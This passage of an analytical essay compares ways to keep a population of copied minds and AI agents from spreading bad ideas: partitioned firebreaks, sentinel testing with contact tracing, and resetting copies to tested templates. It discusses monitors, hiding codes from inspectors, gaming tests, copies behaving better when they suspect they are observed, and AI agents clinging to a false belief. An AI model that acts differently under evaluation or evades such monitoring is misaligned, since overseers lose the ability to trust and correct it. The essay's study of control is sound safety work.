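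Partitions also suit staged exposure. A clan could install an update in one partition, watch it, and then move to the next. The partitions still waiting would serve as a comparison group that the canary copies could hardly influence. The comparison would be less reliable if the partitions did different jobs, since a difference between them might then come from the work and not the update.

### What may cross, and when

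A one-way link lets information leave a partition but not enter it, or the reverse. A clan might keep a reserve partition that can send messages but receives none, so that no bad idea from outside can reach it, but the reserve would gradually fall out of date. A partition that tests risky ideas could instead receive everything and send nothing, but then nobody outside could learn from its work. Any useful result would have to leave through some narrow channel, and harmful ideas might get out through it too.

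A milder restriction is to delay every message between partitions, say by a week. The delay helps only if someone notices trouble in the sending partition during that week and destroys the waiting messages. If every message eventually arrives, the delay doesn't reduce the number of seeds. Copies running at ten times normal speed would experience the week as ten weeks, which gives slow failures more time to show but makes cooperation much more awkward.

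The clan must also decide whether copies may move between partitions or only send written messages. A copy that moves brings all its beliefs and habits with it and can argue for them in person. If a partition needs a specialist from elsewhere, it would be safer to start a fresh copy from the template and give it a short written briefing, though the fresh copy would lack whatever skills the experienced one had picked up.

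Shulman has proposed narrow channels for treaty inspections. He imagines rival states, each governed by copies of a different mind, sending joint teams of copies to check that everyone is obeying a treaty. Their messages would be public, and short so that nobody could hide codes in them. Each member would have an independent way to alert the outside world to a violation. Shulman's aim is to let states admit inspectors without fearing that the inspectors will pass on information useful in an attack, but the same rules could restrict the flow of ideas between partitions.

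A 20-bit message, for example, can select one of about a million prepared phrases, which is enough to order spare parts or raise an alarm but not to present a new argument. A thousand such messages a day would add up to about 2,500 characters, roughly a page of text, so the clan would need to limit their number as well as their length. Making the messages public lets others check them, but it also exposes many more readers to any harmful slogan. Inspectors from another template could read each message before the clan published it.

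Limiting messages can matter more than limiting links. Niu and colleagues show that adding links raises the reproduction number if every link carries a fixed amount of traffic, but leaves it unchanged in their basic model if each sender divides a fixed total among its links. A copy allowed one outside message a month is therefore about equally dangerous whether it writes to one partition or chooses among fifty.

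The limit could also tighten automatically. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend "circuit breakers", modelled on those in financial markets, that set hard limits on how often an AI agent can act or use a tool. A clan could similarly close the links between partitions when traffic suddenly rises. Reid and colleagues warn that suitable limits are hard to choose. A limit that is too low would cut partitions off during an emergency, when traffic rises for good reason.

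### Shared services as hidden links

Partitions that never exchange a message may still depend on the same supplier. A single CrowdStrike file crashed customers' computers whether or not those customers were in contact with one another. In a clan, that supplier might be a reference library, a payment system, a news digest, or the store from which every partition takes fresh copies.

Cell-based services have this weakness as well. AWS's *Control plane and data plane* describes the control plane, which engineers use to create, update, move and monitor cells. If the same control plane serves every cell, a mistaken command can affect all of them. The routing layer is another shared dependency, because customers reach every cell through it. A clan would have much the same problem if it built excellent firebreaks but gave one team of administrators access to every partition.

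Reid and colleagues describe how a shared store can spread a false belief among AI agents. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which they share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The false belief could have spread through the file alone. But the agents also shared a chat and nobody had tried to separate them, so the case doesn't show a firebreak failing. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their author and the evidence behind them.

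A clan should therefore list everything its partitions read, not only whom they talk to. It could also place a harmless, distinctive phrase in one partition and look for it in the others. If the phrase turned up where no permitted message had carried it, the designers would have missed a link.

### What division costs

Some duplication would add little work. If each partition of 10,000 has to train its own specialist for 1,000 hours, the training comes to six minutes per copy instead of a few seconds. Keeping separate libraries, repair teams and administrators would add more, because that work is ongoing. Work that depends on a shared record is also harder to divide. Two partitions that manage the same bank accounts, for instance, have to agree on the balances. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* notes the same difficulty for services that have to remember earlier activity.

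The clan also needs spare capacity so that other partitions can take over from one that has failed. With two partitions, each must be able to double its output, while with ten, the remaining nine each need to produce only about 11 percent more. Adding partitions therefore reduces the spare capacity needed, but increases the administrative work.

The largest drawback of partitions is probably lost coordination. A partition may spend a year on a problem that its neighbour has already solved, and a project that needs 50,000 copies working closely together can't fit into partitions of 10,000. Contact also helps copies correct one another's mistakes. Niu and colleagues calculate that, among 32 agents that each give the right answer 65 percent of the time, each agent needs the answers of 16 others to be right 90 percent of the time by majority vote. In one of their examples, agents adopt a third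 of the false claims they meet, and false claims can multiply once each agent has more than 25 links, so a network with 16 to 25 links per agent can be both accurate and safe. If the agents adopt two-thirds of such claims, the limit falls to about 12 links, which is too few for that accuracy, so no network can be both.

Those figures apply to agents that make independent mistakes. Copies of one mind would often make the same mistake, so asking 16 of them would improve accuracy much less, and cutting the links would also reduce it less.

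### When every partition fails separately

Firebreaks are most valuable against failures that start rarely and spread easily, because they stop a failure from spreading between partitions but not from starting separately in each one. Copies of one mind who work on similar problems may come up with the same bad idea without communicating. Suppose a clan has 100 partitions with perfect firebreaks, and on average one outbreak a year takes hold somewhere in it. An undivided clan would have a 63 percent chance of a general outbreak within the year, while the divided clan would lose about 1 percent of its partitions on average. If 300 outbreaks a year take hold instead, about 95 percent of the partitions will have at least one.

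Making the partitions different would help with failures that start often. A clan could give them different work, install updates at different times, or restart some from older saved states. It could also staff some partitions from another template, but even unrelated minds may share mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each difference also makes partitions harder to compare and less able to take over one another's work.

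## The case for watching sentinels and containing outbreaks

Even when nothing is wrong, firebreaks leave copies in different partitions hardly able to talk to one another. A clan could instead let its members mix freely, test some of them all the time, and act quickly on any copy that fails and the copies around it. Health workers fought smallpox and Ebola this way.

The clan might also lose fewer copies. In the earlier example, with a reproduction number of 2, a bad idea that takes hold in a partition of 10,000 copies converts about 8,000 of them. A clan that found the same idea when only a few hundred copies held it, and stopped it within days, would do better without dividing its copies into partitions. Whether it can catch the idea that early depends on how many copies it tests and how long an affected copy spreads the idea before anyone can detect it.

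### How many copies to test

A sentinel copy does its ordinary job and takes regular tests. Unlike a canary copy, it doesn't receive anything early. Its tests can reveal a rumour or hostile message that never passed through a controlled channel.

If a share p of the clan is affected, n randomly chosen sentinels all miss the problem with probability (1 − p)^n, the formula that *Relevance of Indirect Transmission for Wildlife Disease Surveillance* applies to weekly samples of animals. The chance of finding at least one affected copy is therefore

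1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1 percent of copies are affected, 100 sentinels have a 63 percent chance of including an affected copy, and 299 have a 95 percent chance. These figures are nearly the same for a clan of a million and a clan of a billion. If only 0.01 percent are affected, though, a 95 percent chance requires about 30,000 sentinels.

Fortunately the clan can test again tomorrow, when a growing outbreak will be easier to find. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, give a rule of thumb for the average prevalence at which regular sampling first finds an epidemic:

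E(q*) = rΔ/N,

where r is the epidemic's growth rate, Δ is the time between rounds of testing and N is the number tested in each round. They checked it against simulated epidemics and data from real ones.

The rule follows from a short calculation. While an outbreak is small, its prevalence q grows exponentially at rate r, and tests find affected copies at a rate of qN/Δ. Adding up this rate over time until prevalence reaches q gives qN/(rΔ) expected finds. The chance that the tests have found nothing by then is e^(−qN/(rΔ)), so the prevalence at first detection follows an exponential distribution with an average of rΔ/N.

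In the running example, each affected copy has ten conversations a day, which produce 0.5 converts on average, and has a 0.25 daily chance of dropping the idea. The growth rate r is therefore 0.25 a day, and the outbreak doubles about every 2.8 days. If the clan tests 1,000 copies a day, it will discover the idea, on average, when 0.025 percent of copies hold it, or 250 in a million. About 250 more will have held the idea and dropped it. One time in twenty, more than 750 copies will still be affected at discovery.

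For weekly tests of 1,000 copies, the rule gives an average of 1,750, but the true figure is nearer 2,200 because the outbreak grows almost sixfold between rounds. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* that the rule assumes practically continuous testing.

They also extend it to imperfect tests. If a test can't detect a case until λ days after infection and then detects only a share Se of cases, the average becomes rΔe^(rλ)/(N × Se). A test that misses half of all cases doubles the 250 copies to 500, and one that can't detect a case until a week after infection raises the 250 to about 1,440.

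An early test is worth more to a clan when the failure spreads faster. Mastin and colleagues compared visual inspection of rhododendrons, at £10 a shrub, with a test kit that raised the cost to £16. Inspectors need visible symptoms, which can take 14 days to appear, while the kit works after three days but misses slightly more cases. Inspection was more cost-effective by a factor of 1.9, because the disease grows by only about 0.3 percent a day and detecting it 11 days earlier makes little difference. If the disease grew as fast as the bad idea, the kit would do the same job for about an eighth of the cost of inspection.

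### Which copies to test

Colleagues and customers may notice trouble before tests detect it. *Efficient use of sentinel sites*, a study of honeybee pests in the UK, compares periodic inspections at sentinel sites with the daily chance that someone reports an infection elsewhere. In the clan, 1,000 tests a day give each affected copy only a 0.1 percent daily chance of being tested. If colleagues report 1 percent of affected copies a day, they will usually raise the alarm when about 25 copies are affected, long before the sentinels would. Sentinels are therefore most useful for failures that nobody complains about, such as a change that makes copies more pleasant and less honest.

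A clan should generally choose new sentinels for each round. Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues (2023), in *Using 'sentinel' plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, found that random samples work better than repeated tests of the same plants when every plant faces the same risk. A copy that passed yesterday can fail today only if something converted it overnight. If the clan in the example tested the same 1,000 copies every round, the idea would on average have affected at least 500 copies by the time the clan discovered it, instead of 250.

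When the risk is uneven, it may help to concentrate the tests. *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* models two connected groups, such as plants and the insects that infect them, and finds that sampling only one group is usually cheapest. If bad ideas are most common among copies who deal with strangers, a clan might concentrate its tests on those copies.

Some sentinels could be more sensitive than the rest. Lovell-Read and colleagues studied a bacterium that kills olive trees. Infected olives take about 15 months to show symptoms, while Madagascan periwinkles take about seven weeks. In simulations, planting periwinkles among the olives could substantially reduce the prevalence of the disease by the time it was discovered, although plants that sicken sooner may also infect their neighbours sooner. A clan could similarly use a few unusually impressionable copies as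 sentinels, and delay their outgoing messages so that they don't convert anyone.

### Rings around each case

Once a test finds an affected copy, the clan has to find the others. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes contact tracing as a middle course between treating only known cases, which is cheap but often too weak, and treating everybody, which is expensive. Hidden cases are most likely to be among the contacts of known ones. Tracing and quarantine worked against smallpox, where they were known as the Leicester method, and against SARS, but failed in the British foot-and-mouth epidemic.

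*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Guinea that tested a vaccine by giving it in rings around new cases of Ebola. The researchers took the idea from the surveillance and containment that eradicated smallpox. After each confirmed case, a team listed the patient's contacts, such as household members, visitors and carers, and then the contacts of those contacts. A typical ring had about 80 people. The team closed the list before a random draw decided whether the ring would be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later, so nobody could add or drop people based on the draw.

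The draw assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to delayed vaccination, with about 4,500 people in each group. The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after the draw, to allow time for earlier infections to show and for the vaccine to work. They found none among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, and 16 among the 3,096 people in the delayed rings who were eligible for the vaccine. The vaccine's estimated efficacy was therefore 100 percent, although with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 69 percent.

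The trial is better evidence for the vaccine than for rings, since people in both groups were in rings and had the usual control measures. A clan that had found an outbreak but had no cure would be in a weaker position. Rings were also slow to form, on average about ten days after a patient's first symptoms. In the first ten days after the draw, the immediate rings had 20 cases among eligible people and the delayed rings had 21, so the vaccine made no visible difference at first. The teams never formed rings around 281 of the 476 Ebola cases in Guinea during the trial, mostly because they were still in training.

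### Spread before symptoms

Whether rings and isolation can stop an outbreak depends heavily on how much of the spread happens before anyone can see it. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, call this share θ. It includes spread by people who never develop symptoms. If isolation prevents a share ε of the spread that would follow the appearance of symptoms, the reproduction number falls from R to

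R(1 − ε + εθ).

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and only the silent spread remains, so the outbreak dies out if Rθ is below 1, which means θ must be below 1/R. If R is 3, that limit is one-third. If 10 percent of the spread is silent, each case leads to 0.3 others and the outbreak fades. If 50 percent is silent, each case leads to 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing even though the clan isolates every visible case. Imperfect isolation lowers the limit on θ. With 10 percent silent spread and isolation that is 75 percent effective, the reproduction number is 0.975, just below 1.

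Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four diseases.

| Disease | R | Silent share of spread | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | under 20% | Isolation works if combined with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | Both would have done little early in the pandemic |

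HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is harder to contain, because people pass it on for years before they fall ill. A dangerous conviction might be similarly hard to contain in a clan if copies discussed it with friends long before they acted on it.

These predictions are for a best case without delays. *Model parameters and outbreak control for SARS* (2004) found control of SARS less certain. It estimated a median reproduction number of 0.49 under perfect isolation, but a quarter of the plausible values were above 1, so it recommended using more than one method. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 model in which tracing and isolation succeeded with R above 2.5 when less than 1 percent of the spread came before symptoms. The best-case condition would allow up to 40 percent of the spread to come before symptoms.

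A known case keeps affecting others until it is isolated, so delays count as silent spread. In the running example, where R is 2, silent spread must stay below half of all spread. An affected copy makes half its converts within 2.8 days on average, so the clan would have to isolate each affected copy within 2.8 days of its conversion. Sentinel tests can't do that alone, because they reach only one affected copy in a thousand each day.

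### Tracing copies

Tracing contacts should be much easier among copies than among people, who forget whom they met. By the time 250 copies hold the bad idea, they and the copies that have dropped it will have had about 10,000 conversations about it. A complete contact log would narrow the search to at most 10,000 copies, or 1 percent of the clan. Testing them all would take as many tests as ten days of sentinel monitoring.

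To find those conversations, the clan has to trace backward from the first known case to its source and then forward to everyone else the source talked to. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* recommends tracing in both directions for human outbreaks.

Records of copying would reveal a kind of spread that has no counterpart in human disease. If someone saves an affected copy and starts 500 more from that saved state, all 500 hold the bad idea without having talked to anyone. A record of which saved state each copy came from would identify them at once. It would also show when contact tracing is pointless, because if the affected copies share an origin but have never been in contact, the flaw is probably in the saved state.

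In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with teams of current language-model agents. They planted a single false claim and used message logs to reconstruct how it spread. It reached between 82 and 100 percent of the agents, depending on how the team was organised. In the model they fitted to the results, an agent passed the claim along a given link with a probability of 37 to 92 percent per round and dropped it with a probability of at most 2.5 percent. They then added software that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. With this software running, the claim failed to take over in at least 89 percent of runs.

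That is encouraging, but these agents were collaborating on set tasks through messages that the researchers could read. Even there, Xie and colleagues warn that claims are hard to follow because agents reword them as they pass them on, and that an agent may rely on a claim without stating it. A log can show that two copies talked, but not that one of them was persuaded two days later while thinking the conversation over.

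Partial contact tracing can help when an outbreak can barely grow. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu in people with an R of 1.1. Although 40 percent of infections had no symptoms and health workers traced only 40 percent of contacts, tracing and self-isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than ten.

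The clan would also have gentler options than human quarantine. It could pause every contact of a known case until the results came back. A paused copy experiences no wait, though it may miss a deadline or a friend's birthday. Pausing 10,000 copies for a day would reduce the clan's output that day by 1 percent. If the clan had a patch or a convincing rebuttal, it could give it to the contacts before restarting them, much as the teams in Guinea vaccinated contacts. It could also roll the contacts back to a point before they encountered the idea, and then warn them about it.

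### Outbreaks at machine speed

Copies may exchange ideas much faster than people do. If the number of affected copies doubled every ten minutes instead of every 2.8 days, one copy could become a million in about three hours and 20 minutes. To discover the outbreak when it had reached an average of 250 copies, the clan would need to run about 400,000 tests a day instead of 1,000, spread evenly around the clock. With an R of 2, it would have to isolate each affected copy within ten minutes.

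No committee could meet in that time, so software would have to pause copies automatically. It could act within seconds, but it would also act on every false alarm. If one test in a thousand wrongly reports a problem, 400,000 tests a day will produce 400 false alarms. If each alarm pauses the copy's 40 contacts and the 40 contacts of each of those, the software will order about 640,000 pauses a day in a clan of a million. An attacker who learned how to fail the test on purpose could stop the whole clan.

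At the slower rate, 1,000 tests a day produce about one false alarm a day. If the clan has one real outbreak a year, more than 99 percent of its alarms are false, and the staff who answer them will probably grow careless. A second test would cut false alarms to about one every three years if its errors were independent of the first test's. It wouldn't help if both tests made the same mistake, such as classifying a new joke as a sign of conversion.

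### What counts as a symptom

A clan has to decide what to test for. Possible symptoms include a sudden drop in the quality of a copy's work, an unusual number of messages to colleagues, and the same odd phrase turning up in copies that do different jobs. The clan could also ask a sentinel and its saved state from last month the same question and compare their answers, though the answers will also differ if the sentinel has merely learned something. Once the clan has identified the bad idea, it can test for it directly.

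The choice of symptom affects how much of the spread is silent. Fraser and colleagues note that the silent share for smallpox depends on whether doctors isolate patients at the first fever or wait for the rash. Acting on the fever stops more of the spread, but many other illnesses cause fevers. *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* shows a similar trade-off in a test of how well medical records would reveal 1,000 simulated attacks. In one set of simulations, an alarm that would go off by chance once in two years caught 845 attacks. A looser alarm that would go off by chance every three months, eight times as often, caught 926, about 10 percent more.

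Contact tracing requires a record of every copy's contacts, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter, and it lets the authorities pause anyone connected to a case. It could be used against a complaint about working hours as easily as against a dangerous delusion, so whoever defines the symptoms has considerable power. Firebreaks restrict everyone's contacts, but they don't require anyone to judge what copies believe. A clan could reduce the risk of abuse by having reviewers from another template approve each new definition of a case, and by logging who talked to whom but not what they said. It would then have to test more contacts, because it couldn't check which conversations had carried the idea.

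A clan could also delete old contact records, but this would make slow outbreaks harder to trace. At the growth rate in the example, an idea takes about 22 days to spread from one copy to 250. An idea that grew a tenth as fast would on average have only 25 holders when a sentinel found it, but it would have taken more than four months to reach them. A clan that deleted its records after a month would probably never learn where that idea came from.

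## The case for resetting every copy to a tested state

An idea can spread through a clan for four months only if the copies that hold it keep running. If the clan ended every copy each evening and started fresh ones from the template each morning, no copy could hold a bad idea for more than a day, and the clan wouldn't need contact records to remove it.

Shulman proposed something close to this in 2010. A clan of related emulations would choose one saved state and examine copies of it exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software, until it clearly understood their loyalties. Copies of that state would then work for a short time, and fresh copies would replace them before their values could change. He calls a clan whose members accept this a superorganism, meaning that each member is ready to sacrifice itself for shared aims.

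### What one good test could buy

When copies run for years, test results go out of date as the copies change. With regular resets, the same results apply to every copy each morning, so very thorough testing is practical. Having 1,000 copies do nothing but take tests for a year would use 0.1 percent of that year's labour in a clan of a million.

Resets also stop outbreaks that nobody has noticed. In the earlier example, if no copy can argue for the bad idea for longer than a day, the idea's reproduction number falls from 2 to below 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. Resets work even when the affected copies are happy with how they have changed, because nobody has to recognise the idea as bad.

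A clan that resets every copy to a tested template would need staged exposure only when it changed the template. If it did so once a month, it would have to watch 12 changes a year instead of the separate lives of a million copies.

### Why copies might agree to be replaced

Shulman expects some people to accept deletion because of their beliefs about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connection and continuity. On such a view, losing a day and carrying on from last night's copy might be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers questioned accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she would die. Shulman points out that the survey didn't ask about copies that exist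 side by side.

Others might think that deletion was death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might be willing to die for her country. Whether their agreement would make the deletion right is a separate question. Even an em who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care about one another. If she makes two copies and values them equally, she gets more of what she wants when each values the other as much as itself.

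Competition could then favour the clans that agree. In an open market, Shulman expects owners to make more ems until wages barely cover the cost of hardware. A clan that gained even a modest advantage from using rested copies could outbid its rivals for computing time, leaving ems who refused deletion unable to pay for it. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it.

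Trust among copies would help too. A clan that invented a better way to train its members could lose most of the profit if they copied themselves freely, because wages would fall. Members with the same stable values could agree to limit their copying without patents or courts to enforce the limit. Resets could also build trust between rivals. Shulman proposes regularly returning joint teams of treaty inspectors to a saved state so that they forget what they have seen.

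### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that using only brief copies of one central em could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into a single mind. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

He also doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. If parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing those changes could take a lot of work. He observes that values are shared much more closely within a brain or a small team than across a species or a nation.

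Hanson also doesn't think that ems need shared values to get most of the benefits. Property rights, contracts and trade already coordinate people who want different things, and a clan would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from stealing from it. Ems could also agree, before being copied, that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained em, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

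Most of this is an argument against superorganisms taking over the world, and doesn't show that resets would fail to keep a clan's values stable. If changed values are hard to detect, that is arguably a reason to prefer resets, since a clan that replaces everyone doesn't have to find out who has changed. The loss of specialised skills is a more serious problem.

Hanson expects most em work to be done by spurs, which are copies that last a workday at most. Many spur tasks would take about an hour of the spur's own time. He estimates spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because they need little rest or leisure, but they would give up the chance to learn from their work. He thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a choice not to remember something rather than as a death. Spurs could also protect privacy, since a police spur could search someone's files, report only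 the crimes it found, and then end.

Spurs are less safe than Shulman's copies if the ems they come from keep living and changing. An em who picks up a bad idea passes it to every spur she makes afterward.

### Restarting software before it fails

Software engineers have restarted programs on purpose for decades, because long-running programs accumulate small errors. Such a program may, for instance, fail to release memory it no longer needs or let rounding errors build up. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, define rejuvenation as shutting a program down gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They report that restarting a server at its quietest times makes it available more of the time.

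Andrzejak and Silva (2007), in *Deterministic Models of Software Aging and Optimal Rejuvenation Schedules*, studied a popular web server whose performance declined with the amount of work it had done since its last restart. Most such decline comes from exhausted resources. A mind might similarly change more in a busy day than in a quiet week. If so, a clan should schedule resets by the number of conversations a copy has had rather than by elapsed time.

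Restarting too often wastes time. Dohi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, builds on the work of Huang and colleagues to find the schedule with the lowest expected cost. A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that briefing a fresh copy takes c hours, and that the share of output lost to drift grows by k for every hour a copy runs. If the clan resets each copy every T hours, the average share of output lost is

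c/T + kT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/k). If a briefing takes half an hour and a copy loses 10 percent of its output after 100 hours, the best interval is about 32 hours, and the clan loses about 3.2 percent of its output. Resetting every eight hours would cost about 6.7 percent.

The case for regular resets assumes that drift grows steadily. If a copy changes during its first hour and then stays the same, a reset every 32 hours wastes half an hour and the new copy soon changes just as much. So a clan needs to know how drift grows with running time.

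### How quickly AI models drift

Current AI models already work somewhat as Shulman proposed. Each new conversation starts from the same file, with no memory of earlier sessions unless the software supplies notes from them. Researchers can therefore measure how a model's behaviour changes over a conversation while its file stays fixed. A mind that kept learning as it ran might drift differently.

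*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long work sessions, mostly programming. The researchers copied each session at several points, asked the copy an unrelated question and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the real session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of similar length. After hours of real work, a model that usually denies having preferences might name its favourite programming language.

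The most detailed test used one session of 9,643 steps and measured, on a scale from 0 to 3, how closely each model kept to its usual assistant manner. After real work, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower. Across the 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Newer models vary widely; in a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. The AI judges that scored the answers disagreed about the average size of the shift and even its direction, so the timing of the shift is probably better established than its size.

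Other researchers have found early changes too. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far smaller models departed from the behaviour of a stronger model that kept to the original goal. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. But the conversations lasted only about ten turns, so the researchers could have missed slow drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

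A conversation's topic may affect a model's character more than its length does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked the internal activity of three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How far a model was from its usual character depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on how far it had already moved. Much apparent drift may therefore be a reaction to the current topic, and would fade if the topic changed.

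A model's stated opinions and its actions may change at different speeds. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with each other. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. In a related test of one-sided persuasion, stated opinions shifted early, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. When models read political books instead, some books had a larger effect the more the models read, up to 80,000 tokens (pieces of words).

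A daily reset would thus come too late for many of the changes researchers have measured, though it could stop the slower ones from building up. Fresh starts can still improve work a great deal. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 with the full instructions and 59 with the pieces. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 77, but putting them together in a new conversation raised it to 91. The model kept relying on a wrong guess it had made early on, even when it had all the facts.

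It may be better to reset a copy when it gets confused than to wait until the end of the day. *ERGO* (2025) describes software that monitors a model's uncertainty and resets the conversation when that uncertainty jumps. When instructions arrived in pieces, the software improved average performance by 56.6 percent over ordinary conversations.

### What fresh copies still get wrong

A reset restores any flaw the template had, and even exhaustive tests will miss some flaws. If a saved state passes a million varied tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence. A clan of a million copies that each handle ten tasks a day could have about 30 failures a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real work. Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation and behave especially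 loyally, which would make the results of staged tests look better than they should.

Resets can also help an attacker. Without them, he would have to steal a copy to rehearse on a mind that forgets each attempt. If the clan resets everyone each night, he can try a new argument on an ordinary member every day. The clan would have to record suspicious approaches outside its members' memories and brief each fresh copy on them.

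Resets also cannot stop a failure that starts and finishes within a single shift, such as the spread of an idea whose holders doubled in number every ten minutes. Resetting every copy that evening would remove the idea from their minds, but it might survive in a file they had written, where the next day's copies could read it.

### Who gets the new template first

The larger drawback of resetting is that copies lose what they have learned. For longer jobs, Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what the job requires, saving its state, and making short-lived copies from that state. This preserves the training, but it also gives the clan another saved state to test. If the clan has 10,000 projects and updates the saved state for each one every week, it has to run 10,000 sets of tests a week, and it would probably start to skimp on them.

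Written notes are an easier way to keep what copies have learned. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that kept a memory over 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally declined even though the underlying models stayed the same. Some agents lost details each time they rewrote their notes, and some confused similar entries or gave out-of-date answers. A fresh copy that reads its predecessor's notes may also pick up its predecessor's changes in manner. Ding and colleagues examined 169 cases in which software had summarised a long session to save space, and found that on average this neither removed the shift in behaviour nor made it worse.

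The clan could instead make its best-performing copy the new template. As Hanson's objection implies, that would throw away what the other 999,999 copies had learned. It would also give every member of the clan that one copy's recent experiences the next morning, including any bad idea it had picked up. Competition may push clans to adopt such changes quickly, just as Shulman warns it may with risky alterations to emulation software.

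A clan that keeps any learning therefore still needs staged exposure, although resets make it easier. The clan could start 1,000 copies from the new template one morning and the rest from the old one. Both groups would be equally fresh, and the clan could return to the old template if the new one failed. If no copy runs for more than a day, one day of observation covers the longest that any copy will run.

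Small changes could still build up from one template to the next. Suppose the clan accepts any new template whose honesty score is no more than 2 percent lower than the previous one's. If each new template scores 1 percent lower, every one will pass, and after 50 of them the score will have fallen by about 39 percent. To catch this, the clan has to keep its first template and compare each new one with it as well.

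## The case for speed and the pressure to skip stages

A clan that tries each new template on 1,000 copies for a day gets the benefit a day later than a clan that skips the trial. A day may be a long time in an economy of emulations. Hanson estimates that such an economy would double in size every few weeks. On The Jim Rutt Show, he put the doubling time at roughly a month, compared with about 15 years today, and said the typical emulation would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human.

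The growth estimate depends mainly on factories being able to make workers as quickly as they make machines, and on the way growth sped up with farming and again with industry. It doesn't depend on fast thinking, which Hanson says should add little to growth. In an article quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated that a similar transition would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, so that the economy would double every week to a month, though dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* gives a more cautious estimate of a doubling every few months, or faster.

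The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that the world economy will never double even once a year, because it faces too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In a comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him which bottleneck no technology could ever remove. The case for speed is strongest if Hanson is right, so the examples below use his figures.

### What a year of watching costs

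At 1,000 times human speed, a canary copy lives through a year in about 8.8 hours. If the economy doubles every 30 days, or 720 hours, it grows in that time by

2^(8.8/720) − 1, or about 0.85 percent.

The clan's other copies keep working and growing with the old version during the wait, so the clan doesn't lose that 0.85 percent. It loses only what the update would have added during those hours, plus any advantage its rivals gain. If the update makes copies 10 percent more productive, the clan loses about 53 minutes of output by waiting.

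The wait would be a similar share of a doubling even if the economy grew more slowly. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that their training stays useful. If the economy took three months to double, ems could run at a third of the speed, and a subjective year would still take about a hundredth of a doubling.

Delay slows growth far more when each improvement depends on the one before. Suppose a clan spends one subjective year making each update and another watching it before starting the next. It makes half as many updates as a rival that never waits. If updates account for half of growth and extra hardware for the rest, the cautious clan grows three-quarters as fast. If the rival doubles in size every month, then after six months the cautious clan is about 35 percent of the size of a rival that started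 at the same size.

The clan can avoid most of this loss by working on the next update while the canaries try the last one. Its lag behind its rival then stays at one subjective year. But if the canaries fail, the clan has to throw away whatever it built on the failed update.

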